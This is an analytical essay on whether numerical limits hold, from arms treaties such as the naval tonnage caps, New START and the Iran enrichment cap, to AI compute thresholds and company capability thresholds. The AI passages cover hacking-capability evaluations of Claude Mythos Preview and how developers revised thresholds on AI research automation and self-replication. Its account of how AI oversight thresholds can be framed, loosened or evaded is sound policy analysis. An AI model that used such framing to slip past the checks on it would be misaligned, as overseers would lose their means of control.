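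The case complicates the division between kind and degree. A tank differs in kind from a howitzer, and a fighter aircraft from a tank. Many people treated these as separate thresholds, yet governments crossed each one after months of debate. Like round numbers, the thresholds came in a series, so a government could cross one and plausibly promise to stop at the next. The limit of "no combat troops" had no such series beyond it, apart from small or secret deployments.

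Those deployments did occur. Leaked American documents from early 2023 listed fewer than a hundred special forces personnel from NATO countries in Ukraine. Russia complained about Western involvement but did not treat the deployments as the start of a war with NATO. As with gas, the main limit held despite a small breach that neither side wanted to turn into a crisis.

### Whether a difference in kind is necessary or sufficient

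The most systematic older study of these questions is *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) by the political scientist Richard Smoke. He examined the Spanish Civil War, the Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars, the Crimean War, and the origins of the Seven Years' War. Smoke called the lines that matter "saliencies", which are features of the situation that all sides can notice and that are in some way discrete, so that a participant has either crossed them or not.

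Kirkus Reviews quotes Smoke's definition of escalation as crossing a saliency that marks the current limits of a war. Whoever crosses it cannot know the full consequences, including whether the opponent's reaction will lead to further crossings. Kirkus criticizes Smoke for giving no clear answer to how to keep a limited war limited.

Smoke's definition fits the sinking of the *Athenia* better than the bombing of Germany. After May 1940, British bombing grew far more destructive to civilians through changes that were each hard to recognise as crossing a line. A government that watches only for saliencies can miss this kind of escalation. Smoke also requires that all sides notice the line, and lines that look equally clear on paper can differ in how easy they are to notice. Everyone could notice a large gas attack, but a bomber crew at night often did not know what it had hit.

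A difference in kind was not enough to make a limit hold. The submarine rules rested on one and had the backing of a formal treaty, but they lasted only weeks between Britain and Germany. Countries that kept a limit also had other reasons for restraint, such as a military that disliked the forbidden weapon or an enemy that could retaliate.

A difference in kind probably helped limits hold, but mainly when there were no similar categories close to it. "No gas" and "no NATO combat troops" each gave the parties a single rule to return to after an incident. Limits held less well when the category had many similar ones around it, such as a type of weapon for Ukraine, or when its edges depended on a judgement of degree, such as what counts as a military target. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the limits that held may also have been the easiest to keep.

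It is much harder to judge whether a limit needs a difference in kind to hold, because almost every limit compared here began as a difference in kind. The main exception is the range of the American missiles sent to Ukraine, which the United States kept to one figure for more than a year and then raised twice. But the United States had imposed this limit on itself, and Russia offered no matching restraint. The figures were also technical specifications of existing missiles rather than conspicuous numbers. Both the conspicuousness reading and the tacit-only reading would predict that such figures would not last.

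## Arms treaties written in numbers

The United States set its own limit on the range of the missiles it sent to Ukraine. Arms treaties are a harder test for the strict reading, because in them rivals agreed with each other on numerical limits for battleships, nuclear tests, warheads and enriched uranium. Governments negotiated these limits openly, so the treaties alone cannot refute the tacit-only reading. But some of the limits continued to restrain both sides when no treaty was in force, which is closer to tacit bargaining.

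### Battleships and cruisers by the ton

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five powers capped the total weight of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that everyone stop building at once, and he based the ratio on the fleets the countries already had afloat or under construction.

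Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent of the American total, which is as round a figure as 60. Hughes could defend 60 as the existing balance, so he had an answer to Schelling's question "If not here, where?" He also knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 if pressed, because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. Japan accepted 60 in exchange for a promise from Britain and the United States not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

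The negotiators could not agree on a total for cruisers, so they limited only individual ships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain wanted to keep its new *Hawkins* class, which weighed slightly less than 10,000 tons. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, but after 1922 all five navies built up to the tonnage limit, since a smaller ship might have to fight one of the maximum size.

A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the negotiators defined a "standard displacement" that included crew, ammunition and provisions but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. Each government reported its own figures, and nobody inspected the ships. Observers could count the battleships in a harbour, but a cruiser of 11,000 tons looked much like one of 10,000. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly 1,000 tons or more. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*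 put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British there concluded that it was well over the limit.

Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for cruisers and classed those with guns above 6.1 inches in calibre as heavy and the rest as light. Japan gave its *Mogami* class 6.1-inch guns, counted the ships as light cruisers, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed.

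The system ended because Japan's navy would no longer accept an inferior ratio, not because of this cheating. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. By then the battleship totals had lasted about fourteen years, partly because all the treasuries wanted to save money.

### Nuclear tests up to 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nothing changes abruptly at 150 kilotons, and seismologists could detect far smaller explosions. The two governments chose a level at which they could still develop most of the weapons they wanted.

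At first, each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismograph recordings. Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. But the rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If the difference is 0.3 in magnitude, an analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 375.

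American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how large the correction should be. Officials commonly assumed that even a well-corrected estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists outside government disagreed. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency adopted a method that lowered its estimates.

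The negotiators had foreseen part of the trouble. Since bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They could still dispute how small a breach had to be to count as slight, but a single high reading did not force either government to denounce the treaty.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, using a buried cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

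### 1,550 warheads

The next numbers were ceilings on warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the limits for long-range weapons: 6,000 under the START treaty of 1991, 2,200 under a treaty of 2002, and 1,550 under New START, which took effect in 2011. The two sides haggled over the last figure. In July 2009 their presidents announced that it would lie between 1,500 and 1,675, and their negotiators settled on 1,550, which is neither the midpoint of that range nor an especially round number.

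New START also capped deployed launchers (missiles and heavy bombers) at 700, and all launchers, deployed or not, at 800. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the second cap was meant to stop either country from keeping a reserve that would let it quickly exceed the first.

The two sides also had to agree on what counted as a warhead. They counted the actual warheads on each missile but counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The 43 heavy bombers that the United States had deployed in September 2022 therefore added 43 to its total, although the Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. The rule understated the arsenals, but it gave both governments the same way to calculate the total.

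The United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried. A joint commission met to settle disputes, such as one over how the United States had disabled some of the launch tubes on its submarines. Russia reported 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so the limit evidently mattered to its planners.

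Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the data exchanges stopped too. Yet both governments said they would keep to the central limits, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement that BusinessDay reported. The State Department later judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024, but had not gone far above the central limits. The United States criticised the suspension but did not add warheads in response to the possible excess.

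New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States let the deadline pass without responding (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In November Russia still said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

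### Uranium at 3.67 per cent

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for bombs. Iran agreed with six powers in July 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, both for 15 years.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The State Of The Deal* (2019) quotes Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, who called 3.67 percent "a convenient figure" because it is typical of fuel for power reactors. No scientist had found a danger point there, and Nephew thought the exact cap mattered less than keeping enrichment low. The 300-kilogram limit had more calculation behind it, and followed from a more conspicuous number, one year. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains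 that this limit, together with a cap on centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb to more than a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the plants, but someone still had to decide what counted toward the 300-kilogram limit. The limit referred to uranium hexafluoride, and 300 kilograms of that compound contains only about 203 kilograms of uranium. Some uranium also sticks to the inside of pipes. In January 2017 the JCPOA Joint Commission, which supervised the agreement, ruled on this residue at one plant. Its *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) allowed Iran to leave the residue out of the total after flushing the equipment with depleted uranium until what came out was no richer than natural uranium.

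Critics saw such rulings as a way to move the limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) objected that the commission was making these decisions in secret, and said Iran had exceeded or could exceed the cap without further exemptions. The State Department (2016) replied that the limit was still 300 kilograms and that Iran had never crossed it. Both statements can be true, because a decision about what counts toward the limit changes how much uranium a country may hold but not the number in the agreement.

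President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its main limits. Iran stayed within them for more than a year afterwards, then passed the stockpile cap on 1 July 2019 and the enrichment cap a week later. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) give the dates of the steps that followed. The last column shows the share of the work needed to reach 90 per cent enrichment that is already done at each level, calculated with the standard enrichment formula and assuming the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

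| Highest declared level | Start | Time before the next step | Share of the work towards 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | The agreed cap | – | 59% |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 18 months | 65% |
| 20% | January 2021 | 3 months | 89% |
| 60% | April 2021 | No higher step by June 2025 | 97% |

Iran did pause, and some of the levels where it stopped already meant something to both sides. The first step stayed under 5 per cent, the limit in a 2013 interim deal (Arms Control Association, *APPENDIX C*). The IAEA (2025) defines highly enriched uranium as 20 per cent or more, a level Iran had reached before that deal. Iran also stopped at 60 per cent, where there is no comparable boundary, but for four years it did not declare a move to 90 per cent, the most conspicuous level. In early 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. The inspectors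 concluded that Iran had not accumulated material at that level.

Other explanations fit the pauses about as well. Iran needed uranium enriched to 20 per cent for a research reactor in Tehran. Its parliament ordered a return to 20 per cent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran went to 60 per cent days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant. The timing may therefore reflect Iranian anger or a search for bargaining power more than anything special about the numbers. The small first step, to 4.5 per cent, also resembles salami tactics. Nephew said it had hardly shortened the time to a bomb.

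The stockpile had no such stopping places. Measured as uranium, it grew from the cap of about 203 kilograms to 372 in November 2019, 1,572 in June 2020 and 2,443 that November. By 13 June 2025 it had reached 9,875 kilograms, of which 441 were at up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press report on paNOW. One would expect this from Schelling's question "why not eleven?" once a limit of degree has gone. The difference also has a mechanical cause, because running centrifuges add to a stockpile every day, while the enrichment level rises only when somebody decides to change how the machines operate.

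Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the IAEA does not know. A new cap on kilograms of enriched uranium would mean little until inspectors had found and weighed what Iran already has.

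### A class of missiles defined in kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 looks more like the limits Schelling preferred. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of weapon and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by mid-1991. But the treaty defined that class by range, as ground-launched missiles that could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a missile with a maximum range of 499 kilometres was legal.

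The lower limit caused trouble from the start. Soviet officials gave the range of their Oka missile as 400 kilometres, but American officials thought it could fly farther. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it, which angered his generals. The treaty then named the Oka and the other existing missiles it covered, so nobody had to argue about their range any more. The permitted number was zero, so once the destruction was complete, even one remaining missile would have been a violation.

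The argument returned in 2014, when the United States began accusing Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia eventually put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. American intelligence officials said that Russia had first flown it much farther from a fixed launcher, a kind of test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. By this account, Russia had developed a banned weapon through tests that each looked permissible. Russia put the missile on display in January 2019, but Western officials dismissed the display because a parked missile does not reveal its range.

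The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the 9M729, though American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The ban on a whole class of missiles had lasted three decades, and the dispute that did most to end it was over whether one missile's range fell within the banned limits. The naval rule that separated heavy from light cruisers at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches had the same weakness.

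### What the lasting numbers had in common

These cases contradict the strict reading. Rivals kept to battleship totals for about fourteen years. Rivals also kept to New START's warhead ceiling, with at most a small excess, from 2018, when it became binding, until the treaty expired. The numbers did not have to be conspicuous before the agreements made them so. Nobody would have guessed 1,550 or 3.67 without being told.

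All these agreements came from explicit bargaining and had written counting rules. The rules were often crude, and sometimes plainly wrong about the quantity that mattered, as with the bombers. They were useful because two governments looking at the same objects would reach the same total, which is close to the common signal required in the two-witness model. Consistent with the models, governments quarreled less over compliance with limits on battleships and missile launchers, which they could count, than with limits on explosive yields and missile ranges, which they had to estimate.

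Inspection seems to have less effect on whether limits last than one might expect. The naval powers had none, and neither superpower had any right to measure the other's nuclear tests on site until 1990. Iran accepted the most intrusive inspections of all, but its limits lasted only three and a half years after taking effect in January 2016. Inspectors can remove doubt about whether the other side has crossed a line, but they could not keep Trump in an agreement he disliked for other reasons, and they could not have reconciled the Japanese navy to a 60 per cent ratio.

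A forum for disputes probably helped, since officials could take a complaint there before it became a public accusation. The rulings by the Iran deal's commission on pipes and residue let the parties treat a possible excess as an accounting question. But a forum also lets a government stretch a limit quietly, which is what the critics suspected.

None of these limits collapsed because one side went slightly over and the other then went slightly further. Some cruisers were overweight, some tests fell under the allowance for misjudgment, and Russia may have had a few warheads too many in 2024, but the other parties mostly tolerated these small excesses. The closest case to the slide Schelling feared was the growth of Iran's stockpile beyond its limit, which began only after the United States had left the agreement.

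This record probably makes numerical limits look more effective than they are, because governments tend to sign numbers that suit them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their nuclear modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits, so staying within them may not have required much restraint.

### Restraint without a treaty

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement. Each abstained because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling thought a great deal of arms control might come about this way, with one side acting or abstaining and quietly suggesting that the other do the same.

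Schelling wrote that the parties to a formal negotiation can get by with "a meeting of words" even without a meeting of minds, because the text records what each has promised. Without a text, they have only each other's conduct to go by, so he thought a halt to all nuclear tests was much more likely to last than a selective one, in which each government decided which yields, altitudes and places to allow itself.

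The complete halt lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The 150-kiloton limit lasted longer, though it was barely more binding in law. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they would observe the limit from 1976, and apart from the disputed readings they appear to have done so for the fourteen years until it came into force. A total ban requires governments to give up far more than a cap they can live with, so the two cases are not a fair test of kind against degree. They do show that governments can keep to a numerical limit for a long time through mutual restraint once it is written down.

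The American Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both governments broadly kept to its ceilings on launchers, despite accusations about other provisions. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded a limit of 1,320 by one bomber, and the Soviet government said it would keep observing the ceilings for the time being. New START's limits also outlasted its inspections by several years.

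These episodes narrow the tacit-only reading without refuting it. Schelling's claim was about how rivals *reach* a limit, and in every case here the parties reached the number by talking, then kept to it tacitly. It is hard to see how two rivals could have arrived at a figure such as 1,550 without talking.

On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggested that each country simply pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did the same. He took the number from New START, which China never joined. All three countries are already below it, and satellites can count launchers well enough that he sees no need for inspectors. The pledge would not limit warheads, because satellites cannot see how many each missile carries.

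Even this plan needs a counting rule. Lewis estimates that China has about 492 deployed missiles and bombers, or about 642 if the silos that may be empty all hold missiles. He proposes that each government publish a list of the systems it counts.

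## AI limits written as numbers

Nobody can count an AI model's capability the way satellites count missile launchers, so developers and regulators measure things that tend to rise with it, such as the computation used to train the model or the length of the tasks it can finish. Several limits already use such numbers. They come from laws that a single government enforces and from companies' own policies, not from tacit bargains between rivals, so they are only a partial test of Schelling's argument.

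### Two scales of progress

A language model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, roughly six per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This scale has no natural stopping place, because a developer can always add a little more text or a few more parameters.

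The research organisation METR instead measures what a model can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

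Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Anyone who proposed a limit of 27 hours would have to explain why 30 was unacceptable, and at this pace horizons would grow from 27 to 30 hours in a little over two weeks.

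METR's figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which at the current pace is more than four months of progress each way.

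Real work may give different figures again. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A limit on time horizons would therefore need counting rules at least as detailed as those in the arms treaties, specifying which tasks to use, which people to time and how often the model has to succeed.

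### A jump in hacking ability

Progress sometimes looks more abrupt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

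The index mostly measures exploitation, which means using a known flaw. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

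Some observers had seen no jump. Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum, and others tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became visible when researchers built harder tests.

A model seven months ahead of a trend has still moved along the same scale. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he also thought it had crossed a threshold past which AI hacking became frightening. Both can be true because steady progress can reach a natural discontinuity, such as the weight at which a bridge collapses.

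Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without having a preset numerical limit on hacking ability. Neither the February nor the July 2026 version of its safety policy includes hacking among its capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that call for a response. The company reacted to what it saw as a leap. This fits Schelling's view that people respond more readily to breaks than to increments, but it is a single case, and Anthropic was restraining only its own product.

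### How a measure can create or hide a break

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. A simple calculation shows why results on the two kinds of test can differ. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model gets every step right, and its chance of success is the same on each step.

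| Success on each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

If success on single steps rose gradually from 80 to 99 per cent, a researcher who counted only completed 30-step attacks would see almost none and then a sharp rise.

Researchers have disagreed about this effect. Wei and colleagues (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022) reported that some skills, such as arithmetic with several digits, were absent from smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer works like the 30-step attack. When they scored the same outputs with partial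 credit, the improvement was much smoother.

Complete success is sometimes a better measure than partial credit. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and an attack that fails at the last step may do little damage. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it at all. A government that wanted a visible line could draw it at the first complete success on that test, while a developer that wanted to avoid a limit could point to average progress on the separate steps. Each would be framing the problem to suit itself, as Schelling's skilled negotiators do.

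The underlying difficulty, according to Gregory Lewis in *General capability* (2026), is that no scale of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether ten extra points on a benchmark are the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So people may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model was a leap or a small step.

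### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It is up to the developer to show that a model above the threshold does not pose such risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

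California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not forbid anyone to build a larger model, so a company has much less reason to stay just under the threshold than a navy did to keep its cruisers under the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

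European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, which officials thought would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. President Biden had set a threshold of 10^26 in an executive order two months earlier, higher than any known model at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the 10^26 figure. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at either threshold. Both are conspicuous because they are powers of ten, and California also had Biden's order as a precedent for 10^26.

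With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and that of 10^26 in about 290. An extra hour of training would not make the model noticeably more dangerous. But a law can create a difference in kind at an arbitrary figure, as Lane and colleagues found with age limits. A single enforcer can also apply the figure without guessing what other enforcers will do, as the Environmental Protection Agency can in Hoffman and colleagues' model. If these thresholds last, that will be little evidence of whether rival states could maintain one.

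Better algorithms weaken the link between a compute threshold and the capability it is meant to track. If developers can reach the same capability with a third of the compute each year, after two years a model just below the European threshold of 10^25 operations can do what once took 9 × 10^25. An early example was V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. It outscored the original GPT-4 on many common tests with about a sixth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

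Developers can also add capability after training. A model that uses more computation on each question, or works with other copies of itself, can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Neither law counts the operations a model performs when it is used, so a model below the threshold may outperform one above it.

By the middle of 2025, growing budgets had brought more than 30 known models above the threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. Growing budgets and better algorithms call for opposite corrections. A government that wants its threshold to track capability should lower it as algorithms improve, but one that wants to cover only the few most advanced developers should raise it as spending grows. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. Whether raising a threshold is a concession depends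 on which of these purposes the government had in mind.

### Capability thresholds that companies set for themselves

A company can avoid some of this trouble by defining its thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain levels of ability. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original.

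Some of these thresholds sound like differences in kind, such as whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, but their wording includes a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The word "significantly" matters because an internet search engine already helps them a little.

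AI companies have often acted before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while saying it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability without definitive evidence that it was. It did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare, and in June 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for hacking.

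Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, under the company's rules, the stricter safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. The company can therefore apply them without settling exactly where the model stands. The rule can still confuse outsiders. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how reaching a level differed from being treated as if one had reached it.

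The rule becomes harder to use as models improve, because developers run out of tests that a model can fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours could easily cost more than a million dollars, because timing two people on each would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. At the rate of improvement that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a test built for today's models would be too easy within months.

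Anthropic had the same difficulty with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and wrote that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

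Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made the case weak. The two witnesses in the unravelling model face a similar problem. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the line can add safeguards to its own products, but it has little to show others who are waiting for clear evidence before they make any sacrifice.

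### One threshold in five versions

The clearest record of revision concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Developers worry about this ability because each generation of models could help build the next one faster. The wordings below come from Anthropic's policies and its log of updates.

| Date | What would cross Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
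| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research work, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | A revised test, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

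Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) no longer lists the automation of entry-level research as a separate threshold. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

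The July wording is less precise than it sounds, because the meaning of "double" depends on what one measures. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

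Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour, and that good ideas get harder to find. She estimated that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12. The same company could therefore report that AI has made its work two, three or ten times as fast, depending on which quantity it describes.

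METR gained unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. A threshold of twice the earlier rate lies well inside that range. The shape of the trend was also debatable. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, whereas the unreleased models point to continuing acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the figures and thought they fit quite well with a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one.

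Informed people then disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. In a document for investors, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

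Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers move faster. So the parties have no signal they can all observe. A rival company or a foreign government could expect far less access than METR had.

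### Haggling or correction

If Anthropic had been haggling with itself, its changes would mostly loosen the rules and tend to come just as a model approached them. Some changes fit this description. In October 2024 the company stopped treating AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. The ability became a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before applying its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, one week before the date on which METR judged its models, it specified that the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress constant.

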